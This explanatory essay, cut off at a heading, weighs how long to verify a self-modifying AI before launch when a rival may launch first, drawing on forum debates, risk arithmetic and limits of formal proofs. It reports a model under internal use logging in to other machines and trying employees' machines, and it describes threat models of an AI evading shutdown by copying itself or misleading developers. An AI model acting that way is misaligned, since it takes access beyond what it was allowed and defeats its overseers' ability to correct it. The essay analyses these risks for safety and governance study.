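# How long to verify a self-modifying AI before launch when a less careful developer may launch first

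## The decision and the ideas needed to understand it

A developer that has built an AI able to rewrite itself has to decide when to launch it. Suppose the team has finished the code, tested it many times and believes it is safe. The team could still be wrong, and a mistake in such a system might be impossible to correct after launch. Another month of checking would make such a mistake less likely, but it would also give a less careful developer working on a similar system another month in which to launch first.

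People imagined launching a self-modifying AI long before they could build one. A 2012 post on the web forum LessWrong, *What does the world look like the day before FAI efforts*, is set at ten in the morning on an unnamed day this century. (FAI stands for "Friendly AI", meaning advanced AI that reliably acts in people's interest.) The research is over, the team has tested and retested the code, everyone agrees that the AI is safe, and the team only has to press "Run". The post asks readers to work backwards and suggest what made that day possible, such as money, secrecy, government support, or better technology than anyone else had.

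Two of the people who replied disagreed about whether the scene made sense. One argued that launching a particular design is a one-time event, more like launching a rocket than a website, so the team should design the program, write it and prove it safe before anyone runs it. The other answered that nobody had proved the first aeroplane or the first space rocket safe, and that in what looked like "a frantic race" such precautions would be the first thing developers dropped. The original scene has no rival, and adding one raises the question of how long the team should spend verifying the program before launch.

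### The system and the checks

A self-modifying AI here means one that changes its own code or weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a neural network behaves), or builds a successor and hands over to it. Building a successor also counts because, in that case too, the system that ends up running is no longer the one the checkers examined.

Verification here means all the work a team does before launch to find out whether a design is safe, including mathematical proof, code review by people or programs, and testing. Software engineers often use the word more narrowly, to mean checking a program against its specification, an exact statement of what the system must do. A proof always needs a specification because there must be a precise claim to prove.

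*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) defines a specification S as a set of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is an output that S allows for it. A program meets S on input x if it outputs a y such that (x, y) is in S. If x appears in no pair, the program can do anything on that input, even run forever, and still meet S there.

That gap rarely matters in a payroll program, but an AI acting in the open world will meet many situations that nobody thought to write down, and "do no serious harm" is hard to express as a list of permitted outputs. The definition also assumes a program that takes one input, gives one output and stops. Applying it to a system that interacts with people over weeks requires treating each whole history of interaction as a single input, which Frankl and colleagues concede is somewhat artificial.

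### Launch, and whether a mistake would be final

Launch means running the system with enough freedom or power that nobody could undo a serious mistake. This is different from public release, since a company can sell a weak chatbot to millions of people without launching anything in this sense. It could also launch by accident if a powerful system escaped from a test. In August 2026 eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* noted that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, had disclosed incidents in which advanced models reached real organisations during evaluations, so those models had contact with the outside world before any public release.

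A mistake might be final because a capable enough system with the wrong goals could foresee that its developers would switch it off or alter it, and act first. It could copy itself elsewhere, mislead them, or gain control of things they depend on. If it can also improve itself, it may be considerably more capable by the time anyone notices the fault than it was when last tested. Engineers normally learn from failures, but here the first serious failure could leave nobody able to learn from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of this danger, says flatly in *AGI Ruin* that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

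Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, develop the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A commenter under the forum post *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* quotes a passage from the book's supporting material. The passage divides time into Before and After an AI becomes powerful enough to kill its developers or resist correction. Developers must align the AI (get its goals to match what they intend) Before, and the alignment must hold After, in conditions that nobody has been able to observe.

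People who know the subject dispute this premise. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that the book dwells on reactor and spacecraft accidents and neglects the reactors and spacecraft that worked. It also argues that experience with AI so far does not suggest a single threshold beyond which everything is lost. The commenter replies that weaker systems might well make failed attempts and so give some warning, but that a world in which an AI could confidently expect to succeed would still be new. A reviewer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, finds the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

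Current practice looks much more like repairing a system in use than like launching a rocket. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) allows risk assessment both during development and after deployment, and counts monitoring after release as evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI described returning a model to internal use after it had misbehaved there. The company added new safeguards, replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had pursued misaligned actions, and found that considerably more of those actions were caught. It judged the missed ones to be low severity. In one of these, the model found that a computing resource had disappeared, began logging in to other machines in its owner's workspace, and then tried and failed to log in to other employees' machines.

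If developers could repair every fault this way, choosing a launch date would be an ordinary business decision. But the evidence so far comes from systems their developers could still stop, so it can't establish what would happen with a system they couldn't stop.

There may also be no single day of launch. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) treats launch as one event for clarity, but he accepts that it may really be a long series of advances and deployments, and he expects the main considerations to still apply. That seems broadly right. A gradual launch splits one large decision into many smaller ones, but the same difficulty arises at any step that nobody can reverse.

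### State risk and transition risk

Bostrom writes about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, whether or not it rewrites itself. He compares the decision to develop it to that of a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering risky surgery. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small but slowly rising risk of dying on any given day. Surgery brings a much higher risk of immediate death but, if it succeeds, many more years in better health. The patient might wait for a more skilful surgeon, but the disease would get worse in the meantime. Bostrom rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette, a game that a sensible person simply declines to play.

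The decision involves two kinds of risk. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* defines a state risk as one that comes from being in a particular state, so it adds up for as long as one stays there. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk, which the page also calls a step risk, comes from moving to a new state, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. State risks are a reason to hurry. Whether transition risks favour haste or delay depends on whether waiting makes the step safer. Some dangers involve both kinds of risk. Nuclear weapons posed a transition risk when they were invented, and the arsenals have posed a state risk ever since.

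Launching a self-modifying AI is a transition risk, which verification reduces. The state risk to weigh against it depends on whose interests one counts. Bostrom's 2026 paper considers people now alive, so the state risk includes ordinary deaths from age and disease, about 170,000 a day, and delay looks very harmful. Someone concerned mainly with humanity's survival would count only threats to that survival. According to the reading-group post *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom judged in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the state risks before AI were low compared with the transition risk from AI.

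A rival changes the balance again by adding to the careful developer's state risk, because the chance that the rival has launched grows with every month of checking. For the rival itself, launching is a transition risk, which it incurs once and by choice. In the surgical comparison, a second, clumsier surgeon might come in at any time while the first waits, and operate without asking.

### Measuring a danger that adds up

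Reliability engineers describe this sort of danger with a hazard rate. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from NIST, the American standards agency, defines it as the rate of failure at a given instant among the units that have survived until then. The handbook compares it to a speedometer reading, which describes one moment and may be different the next. Strictly, the term applies to the first failures of things that nobody repairs. That fits a rival's first launch well enough, because a first launch can also happen only once.

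Suppose the hazard of a rival's launch is a steady 2% a month. According to IEEE's *Hazard Function*, the probability that an event has not happened by time t is exp(−H), where H is the hazard added up to that time. After a year H is 0.24, so the chance that the rival has not launched is about 79%, and the chance that it has is about 21%. Simply adding up the twelve months gives 24%, which is slightly too high because the later months matter only if the rival has not launched already. After two years the chance that it has launched is about 38%.

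A steady hazard means that if the first year passes without a launch, the hazard for the next month is still 2%. This is often unrealistic, because a rival that is close to finishing becomes more likely to launch as time passes. If the hazard doubled to 4% a month in the second year, the chance of a launch within two years would be about 51%.

### Repair and information

Checking lets the team find and repair faults, and it also gives them a better idea of how safe the design already is. People easily confuse these two benefits.

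Frankl and colleagues distinguish two ways of testing ordinary software. In debug testing, the tester chooses the inputs most likely to make the program fail. In operational testing, the tester gives the program the same mix of inputs it will meet in use and waits for failures. Debug testing may be better at finding faults, though they stress that this belief lacks real proof. However, debug testing gives no defensible estimate of how reliable the program is afterwards, and it can waste effort on failures that would almost never occur in use. Operational testing does give an estimate, provided that the test inputs resemble real use.

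AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes how OpenAI replays past conversations with a candidate model before releasing it. The company reported that this both improved its estimates of how often the model would misbehave and helped expose a fault, "calculator hacking", before release. Past conversations are a fair sample of future ones as long as people keep using the model in much the same way, but they are a poorer guide to a system that is about to receive powers no earlier model had.

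Testing a design makes the launch safer only if a bad result would stop it. Suppose a team thinks there is a 20% chance that its design is fatally flawed, and has a test that catches a flawed design half the time and never fails a sound one. If the design passes, the chance of a flaw drops to about 11%, although the design hasn't changed. If it fails, it is certainly flawed. Averaged over both results, the expected risk is still 20% if the team launches either way. Bostrom similarly says that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers let the results change what they do. Repair, by contrast, improves the design itself, unless it introduces a new fault.

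### Four quantities

Arguments about when to launch turn on four quantities, two of them about the developer's own system and two about the rival.

Residual risk, written r, is the probability, given the present evidence, that the design would cause catastrophe if the developer launched it now. Because r depends on the evidence, two teams with identical code but different test records would be right to give it different values.

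The checking rate, k, is the proportional rate at which further checking and repair reduce r. If k is 10% a month and r is 20%, a month of work takes r to about 18%. Once r has fallen to 2%, a month of work removes only about 0.2 percentage points. The checking rate may also change over time. Bostrom expects a burst of progress when researchers first have the finished system to work with, and slower progress once they have dealt with the easier problems.

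The rival hazard, h, is the chance per unit of time that another developer launches, given that none has yet. It was 2% a month in the example above. A developer's lead is the time by which it is ahead of the next developer. While the lead lasts, h is low, and the developer can use the time for checking. Governments can think about national leads in the same way. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, reports policy ideas on automated AI research, some of which would extend the American lead to give the country more time to manage the risks.

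The rival's safety, q, is the probability that the rival's system would be safe if launched. With r at 5% and q at 60%, the rival's launch would be eight times as likely to end in catastrophe as the developer's own. A developer can estimate r and k at least roughly from its own work, but it has to guess h and q because they depend on what happens inside another company. A developer that wants to launch soon has a motive to guess that h is high and q is low. Even if q is very low and the estimate is accurate, that is a reason to hurry only if launching first would stop the rival's system or make it harmless.

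## The argument for launching before the checks are complete

If a rival's system would be far more dangerous than one's own, spending a month making one's own slightly safer can do more harm than good, because the rival may launch first. AI researchers and interested amateurs argued about this online between 2008 and 2013. They had no systems to launch, but they raised most of the considerations that still matter.

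### Waiting until the ground is safe

Late in 2002, Yudkowsky realised that the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 would have been fatal, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls his careful arguments for going ahead at full speed, and concludes that a good argument for taking a risk does not make the risk less likely to kill you. He compares AI developers to people about to step on ground that may hide a landmine, and says he should have refused to step until he knew the ground was safe. Being the best project available is no protection either, because a careless rival makes one's own design look good by comparison without removing any fatal flaw in it.

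He had often heard the reply that a developer who stops to work on safety will lose to one who doesn't. He answered with a guess that AI developers can vividly imagine reading that someone else has won, while a mistake of their own that kills six billion people is never quite real to them. He admitted that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking. Even if he was right about them, it would show only that they had weighed the two dangers badly, and the danger from the rival might still be larger.

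Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, made this argument in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that anyone trying to solve safety without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also expected safety to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on solving safety first was unlikely to be first. Yudkowsky replied that safety can't be added to a finished AI as a module, because working out how to make the AI do the right thing is part of designing it. Legg thought this made matters worse, because one small group was then attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods. Most of the AI researchers he talked to thought the idea of safety was "nuts", so it might not be hard to do better than they would. He preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would,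 and he wanted to make the first powerful system as safe as possible because it was probably the one that would matter.

Yudkowsky told him that nobody can see what the problem demands until they stop thinking about their rivals and the clock, and that although a person could in theory attend to both, in practice people can't. That may be good advice for a researcher looking for a design, but it is less useful to a team that has a finished design and must choose a launch date, because that team has to consider when a rival might launch.

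Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, accepted Legg's arithmetic but denied that it applied. He agreed that a developer who knows a plan has a 1% chance of working should carry it out if doom is otherwise 99.9% likely, because it raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 1%. But a developer who adds a few safety measures to a design and hopes for the best doesn't know this, because nobody has worked out that plan's chances. Nesov compared the situation to guessing a key 150 bits long. A person who has found the first 100 bits gains nothing by finding another ten at the last minute, because the lock needs all 150. He also thought that a plan known to have exactly a 1% chance would be very strange, since anyone who understood the problem that well could probably get to 99%.

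Legg and Nesov differed mainly over whether partial safety is worth anything. Tim Tyler, a commenter, thought it was. He expected a range of better and worse outcomes, and warned that a pass-or-fail attitude could cause serious trouble "if the exam isn't being graded that way". Today's AI partly supports his view. OpenAI, for example, can measure how often a model misbehaves and then reduce the rate. But people can still correct these systems, whereas Nesov was talking about a system that they can't.

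Someone posting as Yvain put the question in the form that later models use. Yvain argued that a careful team should continue its safety research until the last moment at which it could still beat its competitors. The team then has to work out the least research after which going full speed ahead gives a better expected result than continuing. Yvain added that anyone planning to wait until completely satisfied must have a low opinion of the competition.

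Yudkowsky was not asking for certainty. When Samantha Atkins asked whether anyone could ever be 100% sure of a design, he replied that even a mathematical proof would not give a probability of 1. Another commenter asked whether he would settle for 99.9% or hold out for 99.99%. If checking removes 10% of the remaining doubt each month, each additional nine takes nearly two years. If a rival has a 2% chance of launching each month, there is more than a one-in-three chance that it launches in that time.

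### Building the system and holding it back

The dispute resumed in October 2010, when the think tank IEET published an essay by Ben Goertzel attacking what he called the "Scary Idea". Goertzel led OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person). The Scary Idea was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without first proving it safe will very probably end the human race. Goertzel attributed it to the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research group, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. People who believed it had been writing to tell him that they hoped his project would fail.

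Goertzel could not find the argument for the idea stated anywhere, so he reconstructed it as four claims. A mind picked at random from all possible minds is unlikely to be friendly to people. Human values are fragile, so an AI with a rough copy of them may soon drift from them. Once AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself very fast (a "hard takeoff"). A hard takeoff will probably go badly unless it starts from a design that someone has proved safe. Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. He also doubted that anyone could produce such a proof for a system efficient enough to build.

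Goertzel's alternative was to build simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study how they behaved. Once researchers had a theory based on experience, humanity could decide together whether to go on, to pause, or to build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. Building the early systems would not count as a launch as long as people could switch them off, so he was arguing for building early and left the launch date open. His plan goes wrong if an early system takes off without warning, but he thought this was very unlikely before some system had obviously matched a highly intelligent human.

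Rivals are also a problem for the plan. Goertzel wanted the work to proceed openly, but he saw a real risk that "nasty people" would take the early systems and hastily build a superhuman one. Open publication would help them. He accepted this partly because he thought delay was dangerous too, since people were dying every day of diseases that AGI might cure, and others were developing dangerous technologies in the meantime. The institute agreed with him about much of this. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), his debate with the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, about fifteen months later, opens with a list of shared beliefs, including that involuntary death is bad and that humanity is on a risky course in general.

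Readers who discussed Goertzel's essay online looked for a position between his and the institute's. One pointed out a continuous range of options, from building an AI and hoping for the best to waiting for a formal proof. Another described the risk as U-shaped in rigour, lowest in the middle, because too little rigour ensures disaster and too much ensures that someone less rigorous finishes first. This reader complained that the institute's supporters talked about a method's chance of success and ignored how long it would take.

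However, the curve is U-shaped only under some conditions. With no rival in sight, more rigour never increases the risk, so the curve doesn't rise on the right. If Nesov was right that safety is a tiny target, the risk stays close to 100% until the work is nearly complete, and a fast enough rival removes the dip altogether. The U has a broad bottom only if partial safety measures reduce the risk and the rival is not too close.

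A third reader proposed building the AGI but withholding self-improvement until there was a proof. The AI could design better versions of itself, but it would hand the code to the researchers instead of running it. It might also help find the proof. A few dozen such AIs, somewhat cleverer than the cleverest people, might do in a year what would take human researchers decades. The reader thought that a project with a lead of a year or so over a reckless one would be safer working this way than refusing to build any AGI before it had a proof, because it would be more likely to keep its lead.

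This proposal is attractive because it separates having the system from launching it. Others in the discussion asked how anyone would limit the AI's intelligence, and what would stop it from modifying itself through a security hole. The question is now practical, because models under evaluation have reached the computers of real organisations, as eWeek reported in August 2026. A team that plans to hold a system back has to check that it can. The proposal also assumes that self-improvement doesn't speed up development much until the AI is well beyond human level. If it does so sooner, the reckless project will use it and the lead will disappear.

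In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (January 2013), Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala saw no reason to expect that a group ahead in the theory of safety would also be first to build an AI. They thought developers who would use any technique that worked, without having to understand it fully, were likely to be faster. Fox and Sotala preferred a 40% chance of achieving 40% safety to a 10% chance of achieving perfect safety. Multiplying the figures gives a 16% chance of a good result for the first option and 10% for the second.

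Yudkowsky objected to the 40%. He had met many people who thought their ideas had a 40% chance of working, and he was sure the real chance was zero, partly because small chances of error accumulate as a system rewrites itself. He argued that people who are content with 40% never think the problem through far enough to discover that the true figure is much lower. By Fox and Sotala's own numbers, the imperfect method stops being the better bet if its chance of being safe is below 25%, and a hunch of 40% could easily be wrong by that much. But Yudkowsky's confidence is open to the same doubt, and Fox and Sotala had already remarked that when people say "99%" from intuition, it really means about 70%.

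Fox and Sotala expected others to build imperfect systems whatever the institute did, and wanted somebody to have safety measures ready for those systems. They were not recommending an early launch either. They accepted that working only on a proof could be right, even with little hope of success, if a hard takeoff was certain to follow soon after the first AGI.

### Five premises

From these exchanges one can put together an argument for launching before the checks are complete. It needs five premises:

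1. A rival exists and is close to having a system of its own.
2. The rival would launch that system.
3. The rival's system would be likelier to cause catastrophe than the developer's own.
4. By launching first, the developer would stop the rival's system or make it harmless.
5. The developer has no less dangerous way of stopping the rival.

If any of these is false, the rival gives the developer no reason to launch early. Even if all five are true, they don't determine when to launch, because another month of checking may still remove more risk than the rival adds. That comparison also depends on the checking rate and the rival hazard.

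**Is the rival close?** The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb reasonably feared that Germany would have one first. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that the German project was nowhere near a weapon, but the American work did not slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project because of this finding, which was very unusual.

An AI developer could easily make the same mistake, because it sees little of its rival's work. If it believes the hazard of a rival launch is 10% a month when it is really 2%, it will put the chance of a rival launch within six months at 45%, when the true chance is 11%. As a precaution, it can write down in advance what evidence about the rival would be a reason to slow down.

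Two companies may race to launch even if the leaders of both would rather wait. Each sees the other preparing, concludes that it means to launch, and prepares faster. Both conclusions are correct, but only because each company is reacting to the other. If either could convince the other that it would wait, neither would have a reason to hurry.

Some rivals would launch despite the risk. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, someone posting as William Quixote disputed the idea that people above a certain level of cleverness would not do something so stupid. The commenter wrote that clever people can be quite willing to risk other people's lives, and that decent people can work for institutions that push them to act against their own values. A rival with many worried employees might therefore still launch. It helps more to know who makes the launch decision there, and whether a bad test result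 has ever changed it, than to know how many employees are worried.

Launching early to pre-empt a rival reduces risk only if the rival's system would be more dangerous on its launch day than the developer's would be on its own. Suppose the developer could launch in January with a system that is 20% likely to be unsafe. The rival would launch in December with a system that is 40% likely to be unsafe today but will be only 20% likely to be unsafe by then. Launching in January to prevent the rival's launch would not reduce the risk, but a developer that compared the two systems as they are now would think it was cutting the risk in half.

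If both teams train and test their AIs in similar ways, any flaw the tests miss is probably present in both systems. A developer that raises its estimate of the rival's risk then has reason to raise its estimate of its own. If both designs are close to hopeless, as Nesov feared, launching first gains little. With a 97% risk from one and 99% from the other, even a launch that was certain to stop the rival would reduce the risk by only two percentage points. Legg's argument is strongest when the developer's own risk is moderate and the rival's is very high.

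**Would launching first stop the rival?** Legg assumed so when he said that the first powerful AI was likely to be the one that mattered. But suppose the developer launches, all goes well, and the rival launches a month later anyway. The world is then exposed to both dangers. Write s for the chance that a launch which goes well stops the rival. If the rival is otherwise certain to launch, and the two systems fail independently, the total probability of catastrophe is

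r + (1 − r)(1 − s)(1 − q).

If the residual risk r is 5% and the rival's safety q is 60%, never launching leaves a 40% risk from the rival's system. Launching first reduces the total risk to 5% if it is certain to stop the rival, and to 24% if it has an even chance of doing so. If it has no chance of stopping the rival, the risk rises to 43%. For a less thoroughly checked system with a residual risk of 20%, launching first is safer than never launching only if it has more than a 37.5% chance of stopping the rival.

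It is not obvious how a launched AI would stop a rival. It could find and repair the security holes that a dangerous AI might exploit, help governments detect dangerous projects, or win so many customers that the rival ran out of money. All of these take time and might leave the rival's system running. It could also disable the rival's computers, but that would be an attack, and a government that backed or protected the rival might retaliate, or even strike first if it saw the launch coming. There may also be several rivals. An AI with a 90% chance of stopping each of five, independently, has only a 59% chance of stopping them all.

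An AI powerful enough to stop every competitor would also do the most damage if it had the wrong goals, and would be the hardest to correct. A more limited system is safer to launch but less likely to stop anyone. A developer therefore can't assume the low residual risk of a limited system while also assuming that the system will end the race. This is the hardest of the five premises to defend.

Two commenters on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* thought that a safety team might not have to win the race. Kingreaper suggested that if one group finished its safety work at about the time another finished a powerful AI, they might be able to combine the two. Nesov similarly suggested that if the safety team could persuade the likely winner that the danger was real, and the winner let it work on the design, the most dangerous project would become a safe one. This would be much less dangerous than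 a premature launch, but the winner would have to listen. If Yudkowsky was right that safety has to be part of the design from the beginning, the winner might also have to start again.

The premise is most plausible when the rival is a secret project run by a hostile government. Nobody outside can persuade its staff, inspect its work or take it to court, and threats or sabotage might be more dangerous than launching. But a developer may face one rival of this kind and three ordinary companies that would respond to regulation or to a good demonstration of the danger. If the companies are the ones close to launching, the secret project is a poor reason to launch before them.

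### Objections that apply to everyone

A rival can use the same argument. If two teams each launch early because they believe the other's system is more dangerous, at least one of them is wrong. Carl Shulman, another commenter in 2008, said that the argument for cutting back on precautions because someone else is more reckless "is not wrong", but that it goes wrong when people apply it in a biased way. A team may be biased because it knows all about its own precautions and hears mostly about its rival's failures. One reader of Goertzel's essay recalled, without being able to find the source, that the Singularity Institute first wanted to build a safe AI itself because it couldn't trust other people, and later realised that it couldn't trust itself either.

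Defenders of an early launch can reply that a self-serving belief may still be true. Some teams are more careful than others, and Yvain thought that anybody who had considered safety at all was already ahead of a competitor who had never thought about it. That is fair, but it needs evidence from someone with nothing to gain. A developer could ask outside reviewers to estimate its own residual risk and the rival's safety from the same kinds of evidence, then check whether they find as large a gap as it does. If the developer has published too little for the reviewers to tell, its rival probably can't tell either, and may be making the same argument for launching early.

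Preparing for an early launch may also speed up the rival. A developer that hires more people, buys more computing power and announces impressive results shows others what is possible and frightens them into working faster. Thieves may steal its code, or employees may leak it. If these effects raised the rival hazard from 2% to 4% a month, the chance of a rival launch within a year would rise from 21% to 38%. The developer would then cite the higher figure as proof that it had been right to hurry, even though its own preparations had helped raise it.

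Even if a launch would stop the rival, making its earlier speed irrelevant, this objection still applies to racing towards that launch. The harm from racing comes first, and it occurs even if the developer's own checks later reveal a flaw and it never launches.

### The unilateralist's curse

Careful, well-meaning teams can also launch too early if there are enough of them. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider a group of people, any one of whom can take a step that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each has to estimate whether the step would do good, and each estimate contains some error. If they all act on their own judgement, someone takes the step whenever the most optimistic of them thinks it worthwhile. In one of their examples, scientists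 accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

Now suppose five teams each have a system ready, and each must decide whether launching now would be better for the world than more checking. Each team's estimate of the value of launching is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. A team launches if its estimate is above zero. The table gives the chance of a launch when one team decides alone, when any of the five can launch, and when all five abide by a majority vote.

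| True value of launching now | One team | Any of five | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (harmful) | 16% | 58% | 3% |
| 0 (neutral) | 50% | 97% | 50% |
| +1 (beneficial) | 84% | over 99% | 97% |

When launching would be harmful, a single team would mistakenly launch about one time in six. If five equally careful and competent teams are each free to launch, at least one will make that mistake more often than not. The team that launches also tends to be the one that errs most in favour of launching. It will probably be the team most frightened of its rivals and most impressed by its own tests. So a team that alone wants to launch has some evidence that it is mistaken.

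A team can correct for this without consulting anyone by setting itself a higher standard. In this example, each team would need an estimate above about 0.83 units, instead of zero, before launching to bring the chance of a harmful launch by any of the five back down to 16%. Voting works better because it almost eliminates harmful launches and still allows 97% of beneficial ones. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a principle of conformity, by which people in this position give weight to the rest of the group's judgement. They might discuss their reasons, adjust their own estimates for the curse, or defer to a majority or to a body with authority over all of them.

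In practice the errors would not be fully independent, because AI developers read the same research, hire from one another and use similar tests. If all five made exactly the same error, they would behave like a single team. The chance of a harmful launch would be 16% again, and a vote would not reduce it. Real developers are presumably somewhere between fully independent errors and identical ones.

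A more serious difficulty is that holding back doesn't stop another team from launching, and each team has to include that possibility in its estimates. If all five teams adopted the higher standard, each would face a lower risk of a rival launching first, so waiting would be safer. But if only four adopted it, they would be leaving the decision to the fifth. The principle is therefore most useful to developers who have some way of knowing that the others are following it.

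### The case against racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes the broader view that it is in the interest of powerful countries and other major developers to speed up their work to reach AGI before their competitors. It argues that racing makes catastrophe much more likely than its supporters admit, partly because it gives safety researchers less chance to be effective and may upset the balance between nuclear powers. Winning may also bring less than expected, since it is doubtful that the winner could completely dominate the losers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could secure most of what racing is supposed to achieve at much lower risk.

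The argument for launching first depends on the launch stopping the rival, which it may not do if the winner cannot dominate the other countries. If the losers keep their armies, computers and AI projects, the winner has added one danger without removing the others. Launching first could also lead to nuclear war. A country that expects to lose all its power to a rival's AI has a reason to use force while it still can, so a first launch is most dangerous when everybody believes it would be decisive.

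The case for cooperation is strong early on, when there is time to negotiate and no one has much to give up. It is weaker for a developer that has a nearly finished system, a rival a few months behind and no agreement. That developer might agree that racing had been a mistake and still have to decide what to do next week. Even so, under this argument the burden of proof falls on anyone who says the alternatives have run out, because people who are racing have usually not spent much effort looking for them.

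### Moving through a minefield

In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, discussed what such a developer could do. He called the developer's choice between moving too fast and moving too slowly the AI deployment problem, and compared developers to people racing across a minefield where a single mine could kill them all. Being in front doesn't make a runner safe, because someone further back can still set off a mine.

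The minefield comparison explains why Karnofsky considers more than the launch date. The developer can look for a safe path by working on alignment, and for the mines by finding out how AI systems go wrong and showing others convincing evidence. It can seek agreements that let everyone slow down. It can publish methods that make AI safer while guarding those that make it more powerful, and protect its model weights from theft. It can help set up monitoring so that governments or other bodies notice a dangerous project and stop it in time. Finally, it can practice what Karnofsky calls defensive deployment, which means using sufficiently safe AI to make the world harder for a dangerous AI to attack, for instance by finding and repairing weaknesses in important software.

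Several of these would make the rival slower or safer, which checking one's own system can't do. Suppose again that the rival hazard is 2% a month and that the rival's system is 60% likely to be safe. The chance that the rival launches within a year and causes a catastrophe is then about 8.5%. If the developer gave the rival a safety method that raised the 60% to 80%, this chance would fall by more than four percentage points, to about 4.3%. If the developer's own system starts with a residual risk of 5% and checking removes 10% of what remains each month, another year of checking would cut that risk by about three and a half points. With these numbers, helping a competitor for a few weeks would reduce risk more than spending another year on one's own code, though the developer could do both.

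All of these measures carry risk. A convincing demonstration of how an AI can go wrong may also show a careless rival what AI is capable of. Some safety methods make systems more useful, so sharing them can speed up the rival's launch. Monitoring requires governments willing to act, and a developer that calls for it will seem to be asking them to hold back its competitors. Defensive deployment may turn into a launch if the AI has to be very powerful to be useful. Still, repairing software is a much narrower job than stopping every rival in the world, so the developer has less to verify before it lets an AI begin.

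## What a proof of safety establishes and what it leaves open

Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove a usable AI safe. However, programmers have proved that several real programs meet their specifications, and AI systems now write such proofs too. An AI could still be dangerous even if the proof of its safety were flawless, because every proof rests on unproved assumptions. A developer with a rival close behind needs to know how much doubt a proof would remove, and whether spending more time on proof would remove the rest.

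### The four parts of a machine-checked proof

Testing shows how a program behaved on the inputs somebody tried, while a proof covers every input by reasoning from the program's text. The proof starts from a specification, which states what the program must do, and a model, which is a mathematical description of the machine that will run the program and of anything else the program relies on. The model might include the assumption that a message sent over a network always arrives. The proof is a chain of steps showing that the program meets the specification if the model is right. Another program, called a checker, confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic.

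People don't have to understand the proof or trust whoever wrote it, because a program can check it. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark compares finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, which is much harder than confirming that it is a needle. He says a checker can be written in 300 lines of Python. However, each of the four parts can let a failure through.

**The specification may be wrong.** The newsletter Computer Things gives an example of a "provably correct" program called inc. The name suggests that it adds 1 to a whole number, but it subtracts 1. Its declaration requires only that it take and return a whole number, which it does. A stricter specification might require the result to be larger than the input, which would rule out subtracting 1 but allow adding 2. Only "the result is the input plus 1" rules out every wrong program. That is easy to write for inc,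 but nobody knows how to write the equivalent for an AI that gives advice, runs companies and designs its successor.

**The model may be wrong.** Whole numbers have no upper limit in mathematics, but a computer usually stores them in a fixed amount of space. Adding 1 to the largest number that fits can give a negative number, so even a correct inc can fail on a real machine. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) mentions a search routine in the standard Java libraries with a bug that went unnoticed for nine years. The bug appeared only with very large lists, when adding two positions gave a number too big to store, so a proof that ignored this limit would have missed it.

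**The proof may have a gap.** Most proof checkers let an author assume a statement and prove it later. If the author forgets to prove it, the proof may establish very little.

**The checker may be wrong.** Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security firm got Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, to accept a very short proof of a theorem that had taken mathematicians more than 350 years. The firm had found a conflict in how Lean extracts part of a string of text. If the part started at an impossibly distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled program gave the whole string. The firm used both results to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved.

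The fault was outside Lean's kernel, the small core that checks a proof's steps. The false proof also relied on Lean's compiler, which anyone could have seen by listing the proof's assumptions. Lean's developers finished fixing the fault five days after the report. Lean (2026) also lists several independent versions of the kernel in different programming languages, so a careful team can check an important proof with more than one. According to Computer Things, bugs in checkers are much rarer than all the other ways verified code goes wrong.

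### Errors in proofs that people check

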